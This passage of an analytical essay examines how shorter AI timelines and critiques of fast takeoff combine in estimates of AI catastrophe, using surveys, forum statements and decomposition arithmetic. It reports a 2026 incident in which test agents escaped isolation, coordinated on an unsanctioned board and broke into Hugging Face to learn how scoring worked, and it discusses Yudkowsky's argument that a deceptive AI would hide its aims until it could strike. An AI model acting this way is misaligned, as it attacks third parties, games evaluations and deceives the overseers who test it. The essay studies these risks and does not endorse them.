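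The assumption that risk falls in a straight line is also questionable. McAleese expected diminishing returns as researchers solved the easier problems, but assumed that their number would grow and their work would become more relevant as the first superintelligence approached, making up for this. One reader replied that reducing the risk from 2% to 1% would surely take longer than reducing it from 50% to 49%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese conceded that he might have underestimated diminishing returns. If each year of research instead removed 2% of the *remaining* risk, which is also one point in the first year, the risk would be 28% for arrival in 2050 and 35% for arrival in 2040. The earlier date would then raise the estimate by a factor of 1.22 rather than 1.45.

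The model also conflicts with another figure McAleese accepted. He called Ord's 10% estimate for the century reasonable and cited the Metaculus forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2041. His line gives a risk of at least 31% for a superintelligence built by 2041. If superintelligence quickly followed AGI, these early arrivals alone would add more than 15 percentage points to the risk this century. For someone who shares Ord's view, his starting risk may be too high, or superintelligence would have to come well after AGI.

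McAleese considered total existential risk, which includes dangers other than AI. He used Bostrom's distinction between *state risks*, which build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable, and *step risks*, which come with a single event such as the creation of superintelligence. He put state risks such as asteroids and nuclear war at only 0.003% a year, far less than the one percentage point a year that he hoped to gain from alignment research. But he put the combined risk this century from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8%, and thought that a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent such disasters. Earlier arrival can therefore raise the risk from AI while lowering other existential risks, a benefit that a catastrophe estimate covering only AI leaves out.

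### Early and late years of safety research

Economists who modelled AI development in 2026 gave safety research a much larger effect. Their models measure danger as a *hazard*, the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a takeoff in which unrestrained development carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. In its calibration, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Adding up the hazard over time gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% means H is about 1.39. Multiplying this by 0.36 gives 0.50, or a probability of 39%. A year of research completed before the takeoff began would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 36 percentage points, compared with one point in McAleese's model.

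Neither figure is a measurement. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. He fits his model to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, including its example of a 75% risk of losing control during a full-speed takeoff lasting a year and a half. He also applies the distinction between state and step risks within AI itself. A deployed system poses a state risk for every month that people use it, while each advance to a stronger system poses a step risk that slower development does not reduce. Slower progress by itself therefore only adds months of exposure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise concludes that an extra month has value only if people learn how to make AI safer during it.

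The gap between one point and 36 points may partly reflect the different periods the models describe. McAleese's figure is an average over decades, most of them before the systems that will matter exist. The newer models describe research during takeoff, when researchers can study highly capable AI and use it to help with the work. Bostrom (2026) distinguishes these periods in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers can study only its precursors and don't know its exact design. Once it exists, he assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about another year of fast progress, after which the easier problems run out.

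If Bostrom is right, an AGI arrival ten years earlier removes ten years of moderate progress but leaves the most productive period intact, so c(t) could rise only slightly. But that period comes after AGI becomes available, and developers benefit from it only if they pause before deploying the system widely. A close competitor may prevent a pause. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The length of the available pause could affect the risk more than a ten-year difference in the arrival date.

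### Forecasts of risk by arrival date

In September 2022, Lifland asked forecasters about c(t) directly in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022). He said he knew of no earlier survey on how the level of AI risk varies with timelines. He also gave his own probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI for each period in which AGI might arrive.

| Arrival of AGI | Probability of arrival | Risk given arrival then | Contribution to total |
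|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 points |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 points |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 points |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **50.45%** |

If he moved 20 points of arrival probability from after 2060 to 2030–2040, a large change in timelines, his total would rise by only 0.20 × (55% − 45%) = 2 points, from about 50% to about 52%. A critique that halved the risk in every period would lower his total by 25 points. Even if he became certain that AGI would arrive in the most dangerous period, his total could not exceed 65%, which is 1.3 times his actual estimate.

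An earlier arrival date raises the estimate much more if the estimate counts only AGI that arrives by a deadline. Lifland's figures imply a 21% chance of AGI arriving by 2040 and causing an existential catastrophe. The same 20-point change, which raises the probability of arrival by 2040 from 37% to 57%, would increase this to 32%. Nearly all of that increase comes from AGI being more likely to arrive before the deadline. Two people could therefore accept the same evidence about timelines and agree on the risk for every period, yet one could report a rise of 11 points and the other a rise of two because only the first used a deadline.

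Lifland explained the shallow slope by dividing his 50% chance of success into three kinds of world. He gave 10 percentage points to worlds where alignment turns out to be fairly easy and timelines hardly matter. He gave another 20 to worlds where success comes mainly through hard technical work, and extra time helps the field grow. The last 20 went to worlds where technical work gets strong help from governance and coordination. He was unsure whether more time would help in those worlds, since developers who cared less about alignment might take the lead, but he leaned slightly towards yes because longer timelines probably bring more warning signs. He called the exercise exploratory and the translation into numbers very rough, and he didn't define AGI.

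The Metaculus question *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) was posted in October 2022 and is still open. Its page gives a risk of 28% if AGI arrives in the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. These appear to be the community's forecasts. Both periods before 2030 show 50%, which may be no more than the default setting. Using the figures for the 2030s onward, moving 20 percentage points of arrival probability from after 2060 to the 2030s adds 2.6 points to the total risk, similar to Lifland's two points. Combined with Lifland's arrival probabilities, the Metaculus figures give a total risk of about 22%, so 2.6 points is a rise of 12%, compared with 4% for Lifland. The question will not resolve until 2125, so forecasters have little to gain from getting it right.

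An informal poll on the forum LessWrong in early 2023 found a similarly modest difference. Respondents gave a median probability of 41% that AGI would cause an extinction-level catastrophe if it arrived before 2100, and 50% if it arrived on 1 January 2030. The averages were 45% and 53%. Only 26 people, including the organiser, had answered the first question when he published the results. They were volunteers from a forum where concern about AI is common, so the size of their estimates is poor evidence of what researchers in general think. About half of all predictions across the poll were below 10% or above 90%. With so few respondents and such divided opinions, a few different answers could move a median by several points. The comparison also understates the effect of the date, because AGI "before 2100" includes AGI in 2030.

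The same respondents did not expect extra resources to achieve much quickly. Their median answer was that spending ten billion dollars as a leading alignment researcher advised would reduce the risk by 3% of its value, for example from 50% to 48.5%. People who expect so little from a large increase in funding have little reason to think a few more years of research would change the risk much.

Newer estimates suggest that some risks may not fall steadily as AI arrives later. In January 2026, two researchers at Forethought gave separate figures for dangers other than AI takeover. The lower and higher of their figures for each arrival date were as follows.

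| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Extreme concentration of power | Other global catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20–24% | 1.5–3% |
| 2035 | 13.5–20% | 3–4% |
| 2045 | 20–25% | 4.5–5% |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all of the world's resources at some point in the following century. The two researchers consider a coup in the United States more likely if AI arrives early and takes off quickly. If AI arrives late, China is more likely to lead, and they think extreme concentration is more likely there. They therefore put this risk lowest for the middle date, 2035. They expect other catastrophes, mainly war and biological weapons, to become more likely with later arrival because the world spends longer in a dangerous period. The researchers called many of their figures guesses and gave none for AI takeover itself. But if rule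 by a tiny group with AI counts as permanent disempowerment, moving the expected date from 2045 to 2035 could lower the estimate, while moving it from 2035 to 2027 could raise it.

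## Did GPT-3 bear only on dates, or also on takeoff and goal-directedness?

GPT-3 was relevant to both F(T) and c, so comparing how much each changed would not separate its effect from that of the critiques. The results that led people to expect advanced AI sooner were also evidence about how it would arrive and what kind of system it would be. Someone who came to believe in scaling had a reason to raise F(T) and a reason to lower c, even if they had never read Christiano or Garfinkel.

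### One belief behind both numbers

If capability depends mainly on scale, as results from GPT-3 onwards suggested, advanced AI would arrive when a developer can afford to train a large enough model. It would also arrive gradually, because somebody would train a smaller and somewhat worse model first.

If advanced AI instead needs several discoveries about how intelligence works, it will probably arrive later, because money can't buy discoveries on a schedule. It may also arrive suddenly, because the last discovery could turn a mediocre system into a very capable one, especially if plenty of fast computers are already available to run it.

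The history of invention doesn't settle which picture is right. In a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned how strongly the low impact of almost all innovations supports the gradual view. He imagined an algorithm, different from current ones, that could reason about science at a human level without huge amounts of computation. Whether such an algorithm is within reach is a fact about the physical world, and a long record of minor innovations is only indirect evidence about it.

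This invented example shows how a change of mind about scaling affects an estimate of catastrophe. If scaling is enough, the person in the example gives advanced AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it arrives. If advanced AI needs new insights, they put those chances at 5% and 30%, and the risk at 40%. GPT-3 and later results then raise their confidence that scaling is enough from 20% to 80%.

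| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F(2036) | 12% | 33% |
| F(2050) | 38% | 62% |
| Catastrophe estimate for 2036 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Catastrophe estimate for 2050 | 11% | 8% |
| Catastrophe estimate with no deadline (AI certain to arrive eventually) | 34% | 16% |

This person now expects AI much sooner, yet only their estimate for 2036 has risen. They have not changed their mind about how dangerous AI would be in either picture. Without the scaling results, they would have kept both of their old numbers, so it would be misleading to say that shorter timelines pushed the estimate up while a critique of sudden takeoff pulled it down.

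### Does a slow takeoff mean that AI matters sooner?

Christiano argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner, because weaker systems would change the world before anybody built superintelligence. In September 2021, Yudkowsky called this framing "disingenuous" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He objected that Christiano was counting back from the moment when superintelligence becomes reachable, and that people who disagree about takeoff also disagree about when that moment comes. Counting forward from 2021, people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected large effects later than Yudkowsky did.

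Each claim is right for its own comparison. Suppose both sides agree that superintelligence becomes reachable in 2050. With a gradual takeoff, AI might transform the economy from 2042, while with a sudden one, little changes until 2050. But if a believer in sudden takeoff thinks the crucial discovery could come in 2030, both economic transformation and superintelligence come later on the gradual path. The choice of milestone for F(T) therefore matters. Cotra's milestone is economic, so a person who accepts Christiano's argument and keeps the same date for superintelligence should expect transformative AI earlier, even without new evidence about AI progress.

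A gradual takeoff may also make superintelligence arrive sooner, because the intermediate systems help to build their successors. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective computation as training AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. In his model, systems between those two points do some of the work of AI research, and including their labour shortens timelines.

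The LessWrong writer Raemon weakly expected the same in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). He reasoned that in a sudden takeoff, developers hardly use AI to develop AI until near the end. He had long assumed that "slow takeoff" meant one that takes more calendar time. Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and fairly long timelines, which made the two easy to confuse. Someone who reports moving towards "slow takeoff" may therefore mean only that they expect AI later.

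GPT-3 did not resolve the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky thought that progress from 2015 to 2020 had gone further in his direction than he himself had predicted, and said that many abilities seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also thought Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing code, had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, since the next-best coding assistant had not been useful. Christiano replied that Codex wasn't useful yet either. He argued that models improve continuously with scale, so what matters is whether developers build the first version of a system before or after the point where it would be a very big deal. He thought they build it somewhat before, and he predicted a series of coding assistants, each slightly less bad than the last.

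Coding assistants have since improved in roughly this way, but Yudkowsky did not dispute that primitive systems would come first. He denied that smooth progress in a technology guarantees smooth effects on the world. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, but in an almost identical pile where the average is 1.001, the reaction keeps growing. He expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AI ended the world, partly because regulation would keep weaker systems from changing much.

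Yudkowsky's reasoning also counts against Garfinkel's hope that deception will show up early in clumsy forms. He argues that an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait, while one that could hide everything would strike. The weaker AI would have to judge its own chances well, which a clumsy deceiver might not do. But if Yudkowsky is right, scaling can shorten timelines and produce many intermediate systems without producing the warnings that make a gradual takeoff safer.

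Very short timelines also weaken Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky asked him whether his prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that if this meant AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, his prediction would have been wrong. He expected smooth progress because, by the time AI became that powerful, competing companies would have invested trillions of dollars in it and left no easy gains for a single laboratory. In 2021 he estimated spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year. Belief in scaling therefore supports a gradual takeoff if it moves the expected date from, say, 2055 to 2040, but supports it less if the date is too close for the industry to grow that much.

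### Lawrence Chan's change of view

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, described how his own views on all these questions had changed together in *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*. He posted it in early 2024, so the changes he describes draw on evidence from after 2022, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public reaction to them.

When Chan started his doctorate in autumn 2018, he largely shared the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He pictured advanced AI as being like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which searches explicitly through possible moves. He thought AGI would need many "key insights" about intelligence, which he says gave him longer timelines and led him to expect a fast takeoff. He would have given less than a 30% chance that the economy would double over a four-year period, as it does in Christiano's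 slow takeoff.

He first became less confident in this outlook in 2018, when OpenAI used large networks and no clever techniques to build a strong video-game player. He came to believe in scaling after GPT-2 in 2019, a year before GPT-3. By 2024 his views had changed as follows.

| | 2018 | Early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Median "probably" 2050–60 | Human-level AI probably by 2035 |
| Takeoff | Fast | Somewhat incremental, with valuable systems well before transformative AI |
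| Catastrophe estimate | No figure given | "Substantially decreased" |

"Probably by 2035" puts his new median no later than 2035, so it moved by at least 15 to 25 years. That is more than Cotra's shift in 2022, and his catastrophe estimate still fell, above all for an AI directly killing everyone. He gives three reasons:

- He has more faith that many people will be reasonable. He counted perhaps 20 full-time AI safety researchers in 2018, and between 300 and 1,000 by the time he wrote.
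- He believes that governance efforts may slow AGI down substantially.
- He thinks it more likely that "winging it", meaning alignment methods without a principled theory behind them, can work for powerful systems.

Gradual takeoff is not on this list. Where Chan does connect takeoff with risk, he now thinks misuse is a larger danger than he used to, largely because a slower takeoff gives people more time to misuse powerful AI. Gradual takeoff may still have contributed indirectly to the fall, since governments and researchers need time to respond. But his account doesn't show how much of the fall came from the takeoff critique.

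His first two reasons concern how people respond to AI, and language models influenced that too. Asked *how did you update on ai safety in 2023*, one forum user reported that their catastrophe estimate had fallen from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had made governments take AI seriously, while their timelines had not changed. Progress that brings AI closer can therefore also lower c by alarming people, which is a third way it can affect c, besides takeoff and goal-directedness.

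Chan's account shows that someone can shorten their timelines sharply and still become more optimistic, but it can't show how much the shorter timelines offset that optimism. He reconstructed his 2018 views years later and gave no probability of catastrophe for either date. He had also become less sure what such a probability means. In 2018 he imagined either instant defeat by an unaligned AI or a utopia, but by 2024 he took many outcomes in between seriously, such as an AI that keeps scans of human brains for trade. His evidence for gradual takeoff is also indirect, since the world economy in early 2024 was growing far too slowly to double in four years.

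Erik Jenner, whose post gave Chan the idea, reported similar changes but came to a different conclusion, that he was "not much more optimistic" overall. *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years* covers roughly 2022 to 2024. In that time his timelines became slightly shorter and he grew more confident that takeoff would be gradual. He worried less that early transformative systems would scheme against people, partly because of work by the safety organisation Redwood Research on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy. But he worried more that laboratories would neglect even simple precautions, or would use early systems safely and then fail with more capable ones.

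Both men's new views may also have a social cause. One reader told Chan that his views had shifted much like those of the average person working on existential risk in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Chan agreed, at least about the direction of the shift. Jenner said he had moved towards the views of Christiano, Redwood and people like them. He thought he had good reasons, but found it hard to separate the effect of their arguments from the effect of mere exposure or a wish to fit in. If a whole community adopts shorter timelines and gradual takeoff together, its members' reports are not independent evidence that one belief led to the other.

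### Text predictors and agents

GPT-3 also seemed to support the critique of goal-directedness. It was trained to predict the next word, not to have any effect on the world, and it became a fairly general system with no apparent goal of its own. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that capable systems must pursue goals. GPT-3 also replaced the more worrying prospect of agents trained from scratch to win games. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, as writing that language models out of the box "aren't agents who are trying to pursue their own goals".

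The words "out of the box" matter because a model that predicts text well can also predict what a person with a goal would write next, and a programmer can turn those predictions into actions. AutoGPT, a program that became popular in spring 2023, made an agent out of a language model without any further training. It gave the model an objective, prompted it for a plan, carried out the steps and fed the results back into the next prompt.

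In April 2023 a LessWrong user complained that many people had raised their estimates of the risk of catastrophe because of shorter timelines, and asked how they had taken into account that language models were so different from the AI they used to imagine. The user argued that these models often fall back on ordinary human wisdom, and that an agent like AutoGPT can't really think in private because it plans in text that people can read.

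Participants gave conflicting answers. One had shortened their timelines but lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because machines now looked likely to understand what people mean by "good" before they could seriously deceive anyone. Another had become more worried because they had expected agency to require elaborate engineering, but AutoGPT had appeared almost immediately. A third agreed that it is safer to teach a system to predict the world before giving it agency than to train it on more and more games, but still thought things would probably go badly.

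Some of the replies were about incentives. One person observed that language models could already contribute to many tasks but could complete few of them without help, so companies that built them into products would have a strong incentive to remove that limitation. The forum user whose estimate fell to 25% also thought that GPT-4 was weak as an agent because it lacked capabilities that later models would have. On this view, GPT-3's lack of goals was temporary, and anyone who lowered c because of it should expect to raise c again.

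Developers can also train for agency directly. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, they reward the outcome of a whole series of actions instead of each predicted word. This strengthens whatever steps led to success, which may include acquiring tools or getting round an obstacle. One sceptic in the 2023 discussion doubted that combining reinforcement learning with language models would lead to anything major. Laboratories now routinely combine the two to build agents, so the models of 2026 are much weaker evidence for the critique than GPT-3 was.

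An incident in July 2026 illustrated the difference. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) is by someone who had found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but, until this attack, had doubted deep down that a serious loss of control was plausible within the next few years.

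The agents' behaviour fits the definition of goal-directedness well, since breaking into another company's systems goes far beyond their task, though nothing in METR's account suggested an aim unconnected with the test. The behaviour counts most against people who had taken extra comfort from GPT-3's lack of goals. It doesn't refute Shah, who expected powerful systems to be agent-like anyway. By 2026 the process that produces AI systems, which Garfinkel had treated as decisive, was producing agents that would attack a third party to learn how a test was scored. The attack also matches what Garfinkel and Shah expected of a gradual takeoff, because the agents failed in public, without killing anyone, while people could still change how they build them.

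## How can the two influences be separated in a stated change of view?

Separating the two influences requires a person's arrival probability and conditional risk, both before and after the change. If someone says only that their overall estimate fell from 10% to 8%, a critique may have lowered their conditional risk while shorter timelines partly offset the drop. The fall could equally mean that their timelines became longer and no critique had any effect.

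### Four steps

1. Fix the event and the deadline, and check that both estimates refer to them.
2. Recover F(T) and c before and after. If the person states only the estimate and F(T), divide the estimate by F(T) to get c.
3. Attribute the change in F(T) to timelines and, for now, the change in c to the premises of the argument.
4. Ask how much of the change in c the person puts down to having less time, and move that part to timelines.

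For example, somebody in 2018 might give advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 (F(2050)) and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does (c). Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2050 would be 10%. If they then halved c to 10% because of the case for gradual takeoff, and later raised F(2050) to 80% because of GPT-3 and the results that followed, their new estimate would be 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%.

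F(T) is often hard to recover because people tend to publish a median date instead of a probability for a chosen year. In the example, 2050 is the person's old median, so F(2050) was 50%. If they told us only that their median had moved to 2038, we would know that F(2050) was now at least 50%, but not whether it was 60% or 85%.

The third step should also include checking that the premise accounts for the fall in c. Suppose the person puts the chance of catastrophe at 35% after a fast takeoff and 5% after a gradual one. If the critique lowers their probability of a fast takeoff from one-half to one-sixth, c falls from 20% to 10%, and the critique explains the whole fall. If they still consider a fast takeoff just as likely but now think it less dangerous, something else changed their mind, perhaps a promising safety technique. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* divides the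 risk in a similar way, giving separate estimates for whether AI systems scheme against people and whether a responsible company has a three-year lead.

### Percentage points and logarithms

The estimate in the example fell by two percentage points. How many points each influence contributed depends on which one we apply first.

| Order | Critique | Shorter timelines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique first | −5 | +3 | −2 |
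| Shorter timelines first | −8 | +6 | −2 |
| Average of the two orders | −6.5 | +4.5 | −2 |

The order matters because F and c are multiplied. A 30-point rise in F adds six points to the estimate when c is 20%, but only three when the critique has already halved c. The three-point difference is the product of the two changes, 0.3 × 0.1, and is due equally to both. It is the extra risk that earlier arrival would have added without the critique.

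Averaging the orders gives half of this product to each influence. Economists use the same method when several factors combine to produce one outcome, as Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain. They treat the factors as players in a cooperative game and average each one's contribution over every order in which the players could join. According to Audoly and colleagues, no other method meets all four of these conditions:

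- the contributions add up to the total;
- the order of the factors makes no difference;
- a factor that never affects the outcome gets zero;
- the contributions scale and add in step with the outcome.

The average is still a convention for dividing up the product and does not describe the person's reasoning. The historical order, here −5 and then +3, shows how the estimate moved over time. But someone who learned the same things in reverse order would end up with the same beliefs, and it would be strange to conclude that shorter timelines had mattered twice as much to them.

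Taking logarithms avoids the problem because ln(F × c) = ln F + ln c, which has no product term. The critique contributes ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69 and shorter timelines contribute ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.47, whichever is applied first. Shorter timelines therefore offset 0.47/0.69, or 0.68, of the critique's effect. Averaging the percentage-point changes over the two orders gives a similar ratio, 4.5/6.5 = 0.69, while the separate orders give 0.60 and 0.75.

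A share of 0.68 means that shorter timelines cancelled about two-thirds of the critique's effect in proportional terms. In absolute terms, the estimate regained three of the five percentage points it had lost, or 60%. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 10% to 5% is equal to one from 1% to 0.5%. That scale suits a comparison between the strength of two reasons, but anyone deciding how much to spend on the danger needs the change in percentage points.

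### One set of numbers, several explanations

Taking logarithms separates F(T) from c, but it does not explain why c changed. If the risk depends on when AI arrives, shorter timelines can change c as well as F(T).

The fourth step deals with this. Suppose the person in the example says that the critique would have lowered c to 8% under their old timelines, and that having less time for safety research raised it back to 10%. The four original numbers stay the same, but the critique now contributes ln(0.08/0.20) = −0.92. Shorter timelines contribute +0.47 through F and ln(0.10/0.08) = +0.22 through c, for a total of +0.69, and the offset share rises to 0.76. For a person who thinks early arrival is safer, the correction lowers the offset share instead.

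A single piece of evidence can also change both F and c, as the scaling results did for some people. Dietzenbacher and Los study the same difficulty in economic statistics in *Structural Decomposition Analyses with Dependent Determinants*. They warn that a decomposition may be biased when factors are fully dependent, meaning that one cannot change without a corresponding change in another. Suppose GPT-3 and later results raised the person's F(2050) to 80% and also lowered c from 20% to 16% by making a gradual takeoff look more likely. The published critiques then account only for the remaining fall in c from 16% to 10%.

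| Explanation of the same four numbers | Critique | Shorter timelines | Scaling results, through takeoff | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critique halved c | −0.69 | +0.47 | 0 | 0.68 |
| The critique cut c to 8% and lost time raised it to 10% | −0.92 | +0.69 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Scaling results cut c to 16% and the critique cut it to 10% | −0.47 | +0.47 | −0.22 | 1.00 |

On the last explanation, shorter timelines fully cancelled the critique, and the estimate fell only because the scaling results also made AI look less dangerous. Audoly and colleagues allow for groups of factors that move together, so we can combine the effect of shorter timelines (+0.47) with the effect of AI looking less dangerous (−0.22). The scaling results then have a total effect of +0.25, which cancels only about half of the critique. The right figure is +0.47 if the question is about the dates, and +0.25 if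 it is about the evidence that changed them.

### Other reasons for an estimate to change

A person's new estimate may refer to a different event than their old one. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024), Isaac King complains that people use "p(doom)", slang for the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, for many different things. These include the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the probability that everyone dies soon after AGI if somebody builds it. A commenter pointed out that someone who expects today's language models to fall short of AGI, but thinks real AGI would be hard to align, could give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

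Christiano's 2023 figures show how much the choice of event matters. According to *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of somebody building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. If he had answered about deaths in one interview and about a ruined future in the next, his estimate would have appeared to rise 2.3-fold without any change of mind, which is a larger change than the halving in the example. Permanent disempowerment causes particular confusion. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count it as doom.

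People also take numbers from each other. In an October 2022 survey, 91 users of two forums said whom they deferred to on timelines, and they most often named themselves and Cotra. One respondent later suspected that their seemingly independent view had come largely from Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. Someone who adopts Cotra's new dates has changed their F(T), so the arithmetic still works. But if they adopt another person's overall catastrophe estimate, they may have no F or c of their own to recover. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* therefore asks people to say whose view they are using and how, and suggests that discussions of catastrophe estimates might benefit from the same habit.

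New arguments for danger can raise c at the same time as timelines shorten, so it is easy to attribute too much of the rise to the timelines. One participant in an April 2023 discussion, *How did LW update p(doom) after LLMs blew up*, had become more worried for two reasons unrelated to when advanced AI will arrive. The first was ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT that somebody had told to destroy humanity, which convinced the participant that an intelligent system can have any goal. The second was how cheap and widely available advanced models would be.

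Sometimes a person takes an old argument more seriously without learning a new one. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that a danger "seems more real" at a gut level once someone has encountered it directly. Published reasons may also be incomplete. Chan left some of his beliefs about AI companies out of *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*. When a reader asked why, he said he did not want to risk annoying METR without checking with its communications staff.

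Memory is another source of error, since few people wrote down F and c in 2018. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the probability of possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After the visits, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates, or reconstruct any they had forgotten. About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

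Someone who has seen what GPT-3 can do may similarly remember having expected rapid progress all along. If the person in the example recalls their old F(2050) as 60% instead of 50%, and remembers c correctly, the offset share drops from 0.68 to 0.42, which would make shorter timelines look less influential than they were. This is an extrapolation, because Fischhoff and Beyth studied forecasts of events that people could check, and nobody yet knows when advanced AI will arrive.

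Rounding can make the two influences hard to separate. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* examines answers to the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, and finds that stated probabilities bunch at multiples of five and ten. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale. If AI researchers do the same, a stated 2% is more exact than a stated 30%. In the example, if the person rounded F and c to the nearest five percentage points, their exact beliefs could give an offset share anywhere from 0.35 to 1.64. Four clearly stated numbers may therefore not be enough to tell whether shorter timelines cancelled the optimism from the critique.

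A political response can also lower c, without showing that the classic argument was unsound. Anyone who skips the check in the third step will count that drop as part of the critique's effect.

### Three statements from 2023

A thread on an effective altruism forum asked what people had changed their minds about in AI during 2023. The user whose estimate fell from around 30% to around 25% gave no event or deadline, but said their timelines had not changed. If F(T) was the same before and after, it cancels out, and c must have fallen by about a sixth whatever the deadline was. Since F(T) cannot exceed 1, c was at least about 30% before and at least about 25% after.

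The statement also shows that shorter timelines had no part in this person's change of view, provided that "timelines" means the whole distribution and not just the median. It gives little evidence about the effect of the critiques. The user, who was about to join the British government's AI safety institute, mainly credited the political response to GPT-4. They had also come to think a slow takeoff more likely and worried less about misaligned AI over the next five years, because language models did not seem very agentic by default. Both of these changes agree with the critiques, but how much they contributed to the fall is unknown. The user had also become more worried about misuse over the next five years. With rounding to the nearest five points, the fall could be anything from almost nothing to ten points.

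Another participant in the thread reported a fall because of a dramatic shift in the "Overton window", the range of policies that people treat as respectable. They called the change moderate rather than massive "because timelines are looking shorter as well". By this account, shorter timelines offset some but not all of the participant's optimism. But that optimism was about politics and did not come from the critiques of 2018 to 2020.

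Nor does the statement show whether the shorter timelines raised the estimate through F(T) or through c. The participant gave no deadline or figures, and their list of changes includes several others that affect c:

- ChatGPT had made them more optimistic about training AI to behave reasonably in ordinary situations.
- New results had made them more optimistic about interpretability.
- They worried more about AI-assisted bioterrorism, cyber-attacks and manipulation, partly because a slow takeoff now looked more likely.
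- They worried more about freely available models that were catching up with GPT-4.

In *How did LW update p(doom) after LLMs blew up*, the participant who expected machines to understand "good" before they could seriously deceive anyone reported shorter timelines and a lower estimate. If the estimate had a fixed deadline, c must have fallen by a larger factor than F(T) rose. The participant attributed both changes to language models, so there is no separate critique to compare with the dates. The shorter timelines had a more visible effect on the participant's plans than on the estimate. The participant felt a new urgency, had lost interest in much of what they used to want to do, and was considering retraining.

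### Questions for a future statement

One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed replacing the single number with p(AGI) and p(doom | AGI), which are close to F and c. Another doubted that this would put the numbers on a firmer footing, and wanted to hear how a development makes catastrophe more or less likely instead of watching an arbitrary figure go up or down. An interviewer can ask for both:

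1. What event do you mean, by what year, and did you mean the same before?
2. How likely is advanced AI by that year, and how likely did you think it was before?
3. How likely is the event if advanced AI arrives by then, and what would you have said before? Did you write the old figures down at the time?
4. If you still had your old timelines but kept everything else you now believe, what would your answer to the third question be?
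5. Which argument or event changed that answer most, and would it have persuaded you without GPT-3 and later models?
6. Which of these numbers did you take from somebody else, and how precisely do you mean them?

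## Why did Joe Carlsmith's estimate rise from 5% to above 10%?

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he said it was above 10%, for the same event and deadline. He gave a reason other than shorter timelines for the increase, although many people's timelines were getting shorter in those years.

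### The six premises

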